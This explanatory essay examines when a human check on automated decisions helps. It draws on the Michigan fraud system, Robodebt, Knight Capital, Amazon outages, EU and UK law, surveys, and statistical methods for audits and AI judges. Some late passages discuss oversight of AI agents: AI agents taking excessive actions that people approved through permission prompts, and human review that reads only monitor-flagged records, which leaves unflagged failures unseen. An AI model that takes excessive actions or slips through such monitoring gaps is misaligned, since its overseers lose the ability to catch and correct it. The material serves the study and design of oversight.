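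The Michigan program followed fixed rules and did not use AI. The same is true of an Australian debt scheme and an American trading program that failed in the same decade. All three are still useful here because they acted on a large scale without a person approving each result, and investigators have documented what went wrong.

### Michigan's fraud findings

The program, called MiDAS, compared what people on unemployment benefits had reported with what their employers had reported. When the two did not match, it sent the person a questionnaire. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, anyone who did not reply within 10 days online, or 14 days by post, was by default found guilty of intentional fraud. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the person also indicated that she had not meant to give false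 information. MiDAS had no way to determine intent, which separates fraud from a mistake. The penalty was two to four times the overpayment, and the agency could collect it by intercepting tax refunds and garnishing wages.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency gave its final figures in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The figures cover findings that people had not appealed.

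| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported a higher figure, 93%, from an earlier review of only some of the cases. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The percentages therefore measure false accusations of fraud, and the program's error rate for overpayments was lower.

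The gap between 85% and 44% does not measure how much the investigators helped, because the agency did not assign cases at random and investigators may have received the ones with more evidence of fraud. The review also left out everyone the investigators cleared. If the two groups of cases had been alike, 85 of every 100 people the computer flagged would have been innocent of fraud. To get the share of false findings down to 44%, investigators would have needed an excellent record, clearing 73 of those 85 people and upholding all 15 sound accusations.

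Investigators did let about 9,900 false accusations through. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report on these cases, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), explains most of them. Of the reversals the agency had made by then, 72% involved wages that it had averaged over a quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter and then lost her job would appear to have earned $500 in each of its 13 weeks, including the weeks when she claimed benefits. An investigator who followed the agency's policy would confirm the accusation, because the mistake was in the policy. In these cases the direction was wrong, and the people doing the final evaluation followed it too.

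The agency's consultant, CSG, had advised that MiDAS should only recommend decisions, for an examiner to review. But CSG had also proposed the averaging, and had urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. Under its plan, an examiner who disagreed with the computer would have needed a manager's approval, so the human in the loop could have avoided trouble by agreeing.

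A person who was free to ask questions would have caught many of the errors. Northern Express (2025) describes a claimant whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. She had to report her pay weekly, so she split each payment evenly between the two weeks. The employer reported what she actually earned each week, the figures didn't match, and MiDAS recorded fraud without human review. Anyone who added up the two weeks would have seen that she had hidden nothing, but it took her a year and a half to clear her name.

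### An accusation that staff approved

The case of Michelle Davison, one of the people who sued, shows how little staff involvement could achieve. Davison had said she was laid off, but her former employer said she had quit. In October 2014 an agency employee opened an investigation, and the agency mailed a questionnaire to the address it had for her. Two weeks later it ruled her ineligible for benefits, but the notice came back undeliverable. In December she phoned the agency with a new address, but it never sent the questionnaire again. In January 2015 it issued a fraud finding for $6,222 plus a $740 penalty. She appealed late and won in May 2017.

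The agency's record of that period lists an employee's name beside every step but one, and the agency's own witness concluded that an examiner had made the findings. The court said Davison's memory was foggy about when she moved, so she may have received the questionnaire after all. Even so, by January the agency had both the returned notice and her new address. An examiner trying to find out whether she had lied would have wanted her answer, but the agency's rules required only confirming that she hadn't replied.

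### Robodebt and averaged incomes

Robodebt, the Australian government's scheme to recover welfare overpayments, also relied on averaging from its start in 2015 until late 2019. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the Department of Human Services took a person's yearly pay from tax records, divided it by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the result with the pay she had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department asked her to explain. If she could not show that she had reported correctly, it demanded money back.

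Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then loses her job. For the other half she correctly reports no income and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. For simplicity, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $100.

| | Actual income per fortnight | Averaged income | Benefit received | Benefit due on averaged income | Supposed debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
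| 13 fortnights in work | $2,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $50 | $0 |
| 13 fortnights out of work | $0 | $1,000 | $500 | $50 | $450 |

The department would ask her to repay 13 × $450 = $5,850, although she owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose pay is the same all year, but people who need benefits for part of a year rarely earn steady pay. The scheme also went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so some people had to find evidence of what they had earned in a particular fortnight years before.

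The computer did the arithmetic correctly, but people had chosen a faulty rule. In 2014 the Department of Social Services received legal advice that averaging, the system's central rule, might not be consistent with the law. The royal commission that later investigated the scheme found that the proposal sent to Cabinet in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. Ministers directed the system by approving that proposal.

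People also evaluated the whole system and passed it. After public criticism, the department paused the scheme in January 2017. That April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme complied with law and policy, and the scheme resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another had misled colleagues preparing the 2015 proposal. The averaging ended only after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of it broke the law. By then the government had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reported.

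It is less clear whether an official checking each debt would have prevented this. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the royal commission's conclusion that "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". An official who asked the woman in the example for her payslips would have dropped the debt, but one who had to treat the average as proof would have confirmed all $5,850, as Michigan's investigators did with averaged wages.

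People could spot the mistake without looking at any individual's file. Peter Whiteford, a professor who later analysed the scheme's data for the royal commission, told ANU Reporter that in 2017 he had warned about averaging. Many recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would make this kind of criticism easier to make and harder to ignore. They include publishing the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, creating a body to audit them, and attaching legal advice to proposals that go to ministers. The commission also wanted staff to consider each person's circumstances before recovering a debt.

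### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

At Knight Capital, an American trading firm, people were watching while the failure happened. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, describes the events. Knight used an automatic router to split customers' share orders into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. In late July 2012, a technician missed one of the router's eight servers when Knight installed new code.

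The eighth server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. This code had counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counting function in 2005 without retesting the rest of the code. The new software reused the signal that had switched the old code on. On 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server with that signal, and it sent out small orders for each of them without stopping. In about 45 minutes Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and it eventually lost over $460 million.

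Knight could not have had a person approve each order. Four million trades in 45 minutes is about 1,500 a second, and at five seconds each, one reviewer would have needed more than 5,500 hours. Slowing the router enough for people to keep up would have defeated its purpose. Reviewing only the 212 customer orders would have been feasible but useless, because nothing was wrong with them. The small orders probably looked ordinary too, and the error was in how many there were.

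The people supervising the system did not stop the failure either. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the old code, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read such messages. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building. Their monitoring screen gave no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when volume was high. Technicians then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run the old code too.

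A person could have prevented the loss by checking the installation. The regulator wrote that a simple double-check could have revealed the missed server, but Knight didn't require one. Once trading had started, an automatic stop would have been much more useful than a person. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could halt trading. Knight's unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it held and shares it owed. At the average rate those positions grew, the account would have passed its limit in about a second.

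Knight's managers had also approved the whole system. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the yearly certification of the firm's risk controls, relying on a report that eight senior employees had signed. The certification contained a drafting error that he did not notice, and the reviews behind it had never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used test data in live trading. It fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

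### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Of these cases, only Amazon's outages of early 2026 involve AI, and the company disputes much of the reporting. Tom's Hardware describes a six-hour disruption that prevented shoppers from completing purchases. Amazon attributed it to a faulty code deployment. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, citing the Financial Times, reported that an internal briefing had linked a "trend of incidents" to AI-assisted changes. It also reported a new rule that a senior engineer must sign off any AI-assisted change by a junior or mid-level engineer.

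Amazon says that the rule does not exist, that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blames its systems for letting one team's error spread too widely. Fortune (2026) adds that, according to the Financial Times, someone deleted the briefing's reference to AI before the meeting it was written for. The deletion could have been a correction or an attempt to avoid embarrassment. Amazon also sells AI coding tools. GeekWire reports that the company had already attributed a December disruption of its cloud service to user error rather than to its AI tool.

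If Amazon's account is right, the AI tool gave advice that an engineer could have rejected, and the error still reached the website. A senior engineer might have known that the wiki page was out of date, but one who looked up the answer in the same wiki would have approved the change. Correcting the page, or limiting how much of the site one change can affect, would not depend on anyone noticing the error.

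If the Financial Times is right that AI-assisted changes caused several outages, the case for a sign-off rule is stronger. But The Decoder notes that Amazon already had ordinary code reviews. The rule would then replace a human check that had failed with another by a more experienced person. To find out whether that works, Amazon would have to compare outages in teams with and without the rule, and count the hours senior engineers spend on sign-offs.

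### What a list of failures leaves out

Nobody can tell from cases like these whether having a person at the end makes failure less likely. Suppose 9,000 companies have a person approve every software change, 1,000 do not, and 1% of each group have a serious failure in a year. A complete list would contain 90 failures with human approval and 10 without, which would make approval look dangerous even though the failure rates are equal. If journalists reported all 10 failures without approval but only 5 of the other 90, going without approval would look dangerous instead.

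Successes are even harder to see, because published cases leave out most of the errors that reviewers catch. If a second technician at Knight had noticed the missed server, he would have copied the code to it, and the regulator would have had nothing to investigate. Published cases also leave out the ordinary days when unattended systems work. Knight's router, for example, normally handled at least 1% of all US trading in listed shares.

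After a disaster, it is also easy to overestimate how much one more check would have helped. The regulator wrote only that a double-check "could have" revealed the missed server. A second technician might have overlooked it too, as the programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues missed most of the planted defects after a warning.

Michigan's figures are more informative because the state reviewed every unappealed fraud finding from the period, not just the ones that reached the newspapers. But we can't tell from them how many innocent people the investigators cleared or how many frauds the agency missed. A company that wanted such rates for its own bug pipeline would have to record every fix, including the bad ones that an engineer stopped and the good ones that she wrongly rejected.

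## What laws and surveys ask of the person at the end

Even a complete record of the errors reviewers catch and miss would not settle who should make a decision. Someone who is refused a loan or a job may think a person should have decided, even if a machine would have decided better. European legislators have written versions of this view into law, and many workers and members of the public share it.

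### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the high-risk fields. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* adds critical infrastructure, and products such as lifts and toys that contain AI. Software that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but a pipeline that repairs an export button normally would not, so Article 14 does not require the accounting company to have anyone approve the pipeline's fixes.

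The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of "automation bias", the term used in the article.

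Most of these duties require a person to supervise the system, not to approve each decision. Article 14 doesn't require an employer to have someone approve each rejection of a job applicant, as long as trained staff can follow what the software is doing and step in. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate there.

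A second person, like a second AI judge, adds much less when the two people tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because they are looking at the same blurred image and the same suggested name.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for most of the listed fields, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for those fields and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A recruitment program that goes on sale in November 2027 could remain exempt permanently if its design never changes significantly. It will be years before anyone can measure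 whether the article prevents harm.

### When a score is the decision

An older EU privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people the right under Article 22 not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In those cases people can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

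A firm might try to get round the word "solely" by having an employee sign whatever the computer recommends, or by splitting the work so that one company calculates a score and another formally decides. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with the second arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved.

A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked the agency what data it held on her and told it to erase some she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said its customers made the actual decisions.

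The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could not use Article 22 to get an explanation from the agency, and the bank could not give her one because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, which binds companies even if no applicant invokes it.

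Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks use the score. The same score might not count as a decision if a lender gave it little weight, and the court did not say how much weight is too much. Suppose a loan officer refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores. She may be following the score blindly and making occasional exceptions for people she knows. Or she may have studied all 100 files and found three good customers whom the score had misjudged. The court's test measures how much the outcome depends on the score, which is the same in both cases, so it can identify an influential score without showing whether the person using it judges applicants well.

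The EU is now rewriting Article 22. Barczentewicz, who favours lighter rules, reports in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) that a May 2026 draft from the Council, which represents the member states, kept the wording about a "right not to be subject" to automated decisions. The European Commission had wanted to make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even when a human could have made it, but the draft moved that point from the binding text to an explanatory note. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026), but talks must wait until the European Parliament has a position too, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

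### Britain's looser rule

The United Kingdom has loosened its general rule rather than waiving it for particular companies, as Utah did. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the British version of Article 22, and the change took effect on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes it as a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system of safeguards.

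A British company may now make significant decisions about people automatically without relying on one of the old exceptions. It must tell those people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. Tighter restrictions still apply, mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or religion.

Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", so an unread signature should not be enough. But ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying which cases have meaningful involvement and which do not. The Act's test for the intelligence services is much weaker. A process is not "entirely automated" if it includes an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision, even if nobody uses it.

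Human intervention on request takes little work because reviewers see only the cases that people complain about, but it misses everyone who doesn't complain. Michigan eventually reversed 85% of the fraud findings that its computer had made alone and that people had not appealed. Some of these people had never seen the notice, and others may have assumed that the state was right. A company that uses a right to complain as its safeguard should also check a random sample of the decisions that nobody contests.

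### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and government at the University of Michigan, thinks laws of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by computer, some emphasised that officials could depart from an algorithm's advice, and some required human input to be meaningful. He argues that they all assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence suggests they cannot.

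If he is right, the rules fail to catch errors and also make it easier for an agency to adopt a bad algorithm, because the agency can answer every criticism by pointing to the official who has the last word. The agency and the company that sold it the algorithm can blame that official when something goes wrong. Suppose legislators would reject an algorithm because it wrongly flags 300 of 10,000 benefit claims as fraudulent, but they approve it after the agency promises that staff will review every flag. If the staff catch 15% of the wrong flags, 255 people still face false accusations, which the promise of review helped to bring about.

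Green proposes moving scrutiny from individual cases to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This would have suited Robodebt well, since anyone who examined the averaging rule could have seen the problem without opening any case files.

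Supporters of oversight can reply that people fail under bad conditions, which a law can improve. Green himself mentions that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule (Hindi, 2025, *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*). Article 14 is partly an attempt to fix such problems, because it puts duties on the developer as well as the overseer. The experiments on permission prompts support this reply up to a point. People blocked about 60% of excessive actions when the prompts were few and in plain language, compared with 14% of dangerous commands in long coding sessions. But making people aware of the danger isn't enough, since the programmers Dissanayake and colleagues studied missed most of the defects despite a warning.

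Another reply is that oversight has purposes besides catching wrong answers. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* traces the idea to principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Those principles present oversight as a protection against misuse and uses the developer never intended. A manager doesn't have to be better than the software at ranking job applicants to notice that a colleague has started using it to choose whom to dismiss. An official can also ask a claimant for facts the computer never had, such as whether her employer pays her every two weeks.

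Both replies are good reasons to keep some people in the system, but neither justifies a rule that relies on officials to correct a faulty algorithm case by case. Even someone who disagrees with the rest of Green's argument would find it hard to object to his demand for evidence. An agency that expects its reviewers to catch errors can test this by planting some and counting how many they catch.

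### Responsibility without control

Weak oversight can also be unfair to the overseer. In 1985 the engineer David Woods warned that a person working with an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice, might remain responsible for decisions the machine had in effect taken over. If she can't tell when its advice is wrong, she can only accept or reject all of it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, protecting the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

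This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a proper check of a benefit decision takes 12 minutes, so a reviewer can do 40 in an eight-hour day, but her manager sends her 200. She has to skim most of them. When one turns out to be wrong, her approval is on record, even though her manager made the error likely by sending her so many.

Whether an arrangement is unfair in this way depends on what the person could have done and what happens to her afterwards. On Anthropic's Claude Code team, whoever merges a small or medium change normally has to repair it if it fails, even if nobody read it, so people can be responsible for changes they don't fully understand. But they choose whether to merge, can ask for a reviewer first and can undo the change afterwards, and the usual consequence is some repair work. The same rule would be much harder to defend if the company dismissed people for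 faults they had no time to look for.

### Who answers when nobody judged the result

The law often holds a company responsible for things that no employee considered individually. So the need for accountability, which leads many people to want a human at the end, doesn't mean that a person must judge each result. Under the GDPR, the organisation that controls the processing is responsible for it and must be able to show that it complied. In the SCHUFA case, the score fell under Article 22 even though no employee had considered the woman's loan. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act also let the EU's AI Office fine certain companies that ignore its orders up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day, which is up to €50,000 a day for a company with a turnover of €365 million a year.

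An insurer can also be responsible for a whole class of results. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an approved and insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victims, whether or not anyone judged the manoeuvre that caused the crash. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

The accounting company could do the same for its bug fixes. Suppose it releases 10,000 a year, one in fifty is bad, and each bad one costs customers $400 on average.

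| | An engineer reviews every fix, no insurance | No review, full insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of review at $15 each | $150,000 | $0 |
| Bad fixes released | 100 | 200 |
| Harm to customers | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Compensation that customers can count on | $0 | $80,000 |

Insurance would cost at least $80,000, plus the insurer's expenses and profit. It would probably still be cheaper than the reviews, and every customer who suffered a loss would get her money back. Customers would face twice as many faults, but someone would more reliably be answerable for them.

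Blaming the company also puts responsibility on the party with most of the control. A reviewer can stop one bad decision, while the company can change the rule, retrain the model, hire more reviewers or withdraw the product.

This solution has limits. Insurers need a rough idea of how often things go wrong, and one mistake in a shared rule can produce many claims at once, as it did for the 381,000 people affected by Robodebt. Companies also try to limit what they owe, as Doctronic did in its original terms of service. And a payment doesn't explain a decision, so it would not have told the woman in the SCHUFA case what had gone into her score, which is what she wanted to know.

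Money cannot make up for wrongly imprisoning someone or taking a child from her parents. In such cases, people may want not only an accurate decision and somebody to sue, but also a person who hears their side before deciding and could decide either way. This is the best argument for human authority, because making machines more accurate does not weaken it. But it applies only to serious decisions that go against someone. It does not give a bank a reason to have an employee review every loan its software approves, and it does not apply to an export button.

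### What developers, workers and the public want

For its AI Code Review Report 2026, the software publication LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished the questionnaire. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the report. The figures come from Kerner (2026), *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*.

| What respondents reported | Share |
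|---|---|
| Developers review most or all AI-generated code by hand before merging it | 82% |
| They understand the intent of the code but not every detail | 58% |
| They are very confident that they understand AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones | 26% |
| Their organisation tracks defects that reach users | 22% |
| Reviewers regularly have enough context to judge a change's impact on the wider system | 18% |

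Reviewing by hand is therefore common among these respondents, but many don't fully understand what they review. Few of their employers collect the figures that would show whether the reviews work. The 82% may also be too high, since it records what people say developers do. He and colleagues instead used data from one company's code repository and found that about a third of changes had no human review by April 2026. The two groups may differ, but people also tend to report the practice they are supposed to follow.

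The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review, so it gains if readers conclude that human reviewers are overloaded. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that people skim because nobody can read so much code line by line. He also said that most low-risk changes at his company ship without human review. His remarks are consistent with the survey, but they also serve his company's commercial interest.

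LeadDev also asked who is accountable if one AI agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of the respondents, 48% chose the person who requested the change, and only 14% chose the person who approved it. About half were therefore willing to hold the requester accountable for code that no person had judged. The low figure for approvers is weak evidence that reviewers are not a moral crumple zone in software, because the scenario gives the reviewing and merging to machines and leaves a human approver little to do. Respondents might have answered differently about a colleague who had read the change and clicked "approve".

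Workers in other occupations want varying amounts of control. Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 American workers about 844 tasks in 104 occupations. They rated how much human involvement they wanted in each task on a five-point scale, from AI doing all of it to a person being essential throughout. The middle point, an equal partnership, was the most common preference in 47 of the occupations. Workers often wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary.

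Workers may know things about their jobs that the experts don't. They also have an interest in keeping the work, and some enjoy it. An answer on a five-point scale doesn't show which of these reasons led to it, or whether someone who wants an equal partnership wants to set the task, judge the result or share the work in between. The survey therefore offers only limited support for the idea that people should both set the task and judge the result.

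In December 2022 the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, asked 11,004 American adults about AI in hiring. 71% opposed letting AI make the final hiring decision and 7% favoured it. Yet 47% thought AI would be better than people at treating all applicants the same way, and only 15% thought it would be worse. Many respondents must therefore have opposed letting AI decide without thinking it would be less consistent, as one would expect if they cared about who makes the decision as well as its accuracy. The survey took place weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and opinions may have changed since.

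The wording matters here too, since most respondents wanted a person to make the final hiring decision, but only 41% opposed using AI to review applications. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, software rejects 900, and a manager reads the other 100 applications and hires one person. The manager made the final decision, but nobody read the applications of 900 of the 999 people who were turned down. Under the reasoning of the SCHUFA ruling, the software probably made a decision about each of those 900.

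Legislators have good reason to consider people's wish for control as evidence of what they value, but it doesn't show that the control will work. In Yan's experiment, participants who told an AI assistant to ask them before acting still approved two thirds of the excessive actions it asked about.

People may reasonably prefer a human decision that is a little less accurate, but they can't weigh that choice without knowing how much less accurate it is. A more useful survey would give respondents figures, say that a manager wrongly rejects 12 of every 100 good applicants and the software wrongly rejects 8, and then ask who should decide. Varying the numbers would show how many extra mistakes people would accept to have a person decide.

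## How to remove a person from either end safely

It is up to people to say how many extra mistakes they would accept in return for a human decision. But where nobody claims a right to a human decision, as with a bug fix, a company can calculate whether a human check is worth its cost, and it should do so before removing the person.

### What a check is worth

The average value of checking one result is

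V = p·d·L − c,

where p is the share of results that are wrong, d is the share of wrong results that the check catches, L is the average loss from a wrong result that gets through, and c is the cost of one check. L should include losses to customers as well as the company's own.

Suppose one result in 1,000 is wrong and each error costs $10,000. A perfect check would then be worth $10 per result. The table uses the detection rates from Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, which may not apply to other work.

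| Check | Errors caught | Value per result, before its cost |
|---|---|---|
| A person alone | 13.6% | $1.36 |
| A machine alone | 89% | $8.90 |
| A person, added to the machine | 0.6% more | $0.06 |

At $60 an hour, $1.36 pays for 82 seconds of a reviewer's time, and 6 cents for less than four seconds. On these numbers, a company that already has the machine should not pay anyone to repeat its work.

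The formula leaves out the cost of good results that a check stops by mistake. If the check stops a share f of good results and each mistake costs F, the value falls by (1 − p)·f·F. Stopping 0.4% of good results costs about 2 cents per result if each mistake costs $5, but stopping 10% costs about $5 per result if each mistake costs $50.

An average loss can also hide rare disasters. If 999 of every 1,000 errors cost $5,000 each and the other costs $5 million, the average is still about $10,000. But a check that catches 89% of the $5,000 errors and never catches the $5 million one is worth about $4.45 per result, half the figure in the table. The company should therefore estimate p, d and L separately for display fixes and payment fixes.

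### How many cases it takes

The $15 review catches half of all bad fixes. If a bad fix costs $10,000, the review saves money only when more than 0.3% of fixes are bad, since 0.003 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $15. To justify dropping the review to save money, the company needs evidence that fewer than 0.3% of fixes are bad.

A run of successes can provide that evidence. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After n cases without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. The company would therefore need about 1,000 good fixes in a row. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical note for surgeons, recommends calculating this limit instead of assuming that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong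 yet.

The rule assumes that someone notices every failure. If reviewers catch only a share d of failures, the limit rises to about 3/(n·d). After 1,000 fixes in which a reviewer found nothing wrong, the limit is 0.3% if she catches every failure, 0.6% if she catches half, and 2.2% if she catches 13.6%. A trial meant to justify dropping ordinary review therefore needs much more careful review than usual.

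The company can estimate d by planting faults. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends repeating this over time, and says that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. The estimate will be rough. A reviewer who finds 30 of 50 planted faults could have a true detection rate between about 45% and 74%.

The rule of three shows how much Utah's stages of shrinking review could establish, even if nothing went wrong in them.

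| Stages completed without a failure | Patients | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nolla, first stage | 100 | 3% |
| Doctronic, first phase | 250 | 1.2% |
| Nolla, first two stages | 500 | 0.6% |
| Doctronic, first two phases | 1,250 | 0.24% |
| Enough to show fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 0.01% |

A rate of 0.24% would mean 240 failures among 100,000 patients. That might still be better than what patients get now, but the state would need the failure rate for ordinary renewals to compare. These limits also apply only to patients who use the system as intended, because results from a thousand honest patients would not show what a dishonest patient could make the system do. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, outside testers who tried to misuse Doctronic's system reported potential vulnerabilities.

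Nolla's pass mark of 95% agreement has a similar weakness. If the app agrees with physicians on 95 of 100 prescriptions, its true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10%. An app with a true disagreement rate of 10% would have a 6% chance of passing, and one with a true rate of 5% would fail in 38% of trials.

Only patients who should be refused can test the stricter-sounding rule that the app must miss no "hard stops". If there were five such patients among the first 100 and the app referred all five, it might still miss up to 45% of them in the long run. (This figure is calculated exactly because the rule of three is too rough for so few cases.) The state could lower that limit to 1% by running the app on 300 invented patients with disqualifying conditions, although real patients may describe their conditions less clearly.

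Some failure rates are too low to establish by counting. A company whose pipeline makes 10,000 fixes a year would need three years without a failure to show a rate below 1 in 10,000, and it would probably have replaced the model several times by then. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that industries such as aviation and nuclear power never consider product testing sufficient on its own and also want evidence about the process and organisation behind the product. A software company that cannot show that a disaster is rare enough can instead make it impossible for the agent to cause one, for example by giving it no access to the payment system.

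### Audits after the person has left

A company that stops having someone approve each result still has to notice if errors become more common. Suppose a pipeline produces 1,000 results a month, each with a 0.5% chance of being wrong, and someone audits 100 of them. The chance that the sample contains at least one error is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39%. If the auditor recognises only half the errors she sees, her chance of finding at least one falls to 22%.

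A clean audit is only weak reassurance. Even a perfect auditor would need six months to have a 95% chance of finding an error, and by then about 30 wrong results would have taken effect.

The sample also has to be random. *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends reviewing a representative sample of all outputs, whatever scores the automatic checks gave them, because those checks may not yet cover some kinds of failure. Reviewing only flagged cases can't reveal those failures. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 records of its internal agents' work each week, and that people read about 50 of those, chosen after automatic filtering. Reading these 50 can show whether the flags were justified, but not what the monitors failed to flag.

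### Correcting an AI judge with a few human grades

A small human sample is more informative when the company combines it with a large number of AI verdicts. In prediction-powered inference, an AI judge grades everything, people grade a random sample, and the difference between them on that sample corrects the judge's average:

share of good results = a − (1/m) Σ(Jᵢ − Hᵢ).

Here a is the share that the judge passes among results only it has graded, and m is the number of results that people have graded too. For each of those m results, J is 1 if the judge passes it and 0 if not, and H is defined the same way for the human grader.

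Suppose the judge passes 9,600 of 10,000 bug fixes. Engineers and the judge both grade a separate random sample of 400 fixes, and the judge passes 384 while the engineers pass 368. The judge's pass rate on the sample is too high by 16/400, or 4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 fixes is 96% − 4% = 92%. About 8% of the fixes are therefore bad, twice the 4% that the judge rejected.

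*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives an example in which a student tests whether a new instruction makes an AI system write more plainly. The AI judge rewards long answers and the new instruction shortens them, so the instruction seems not to help. To correct this, the student grades 15 random answers from each version without knowing which version each came from. The paper explains that this method works even if nobody knows how the judge is biased, but the sample must be random and the human grades must be good.

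The AI verdicts may add less precision than expected. If the difference of 16 in the bug-fix sample came from 20 bad fixes the judge passed and 4 good ones it rejected, the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* gives a margin of error of 2.4 points either way. The 400 human grades alone would give 2.7 points, so adding the 10,000 AI verdicts would improve precision about as much as adding 90 human grades.

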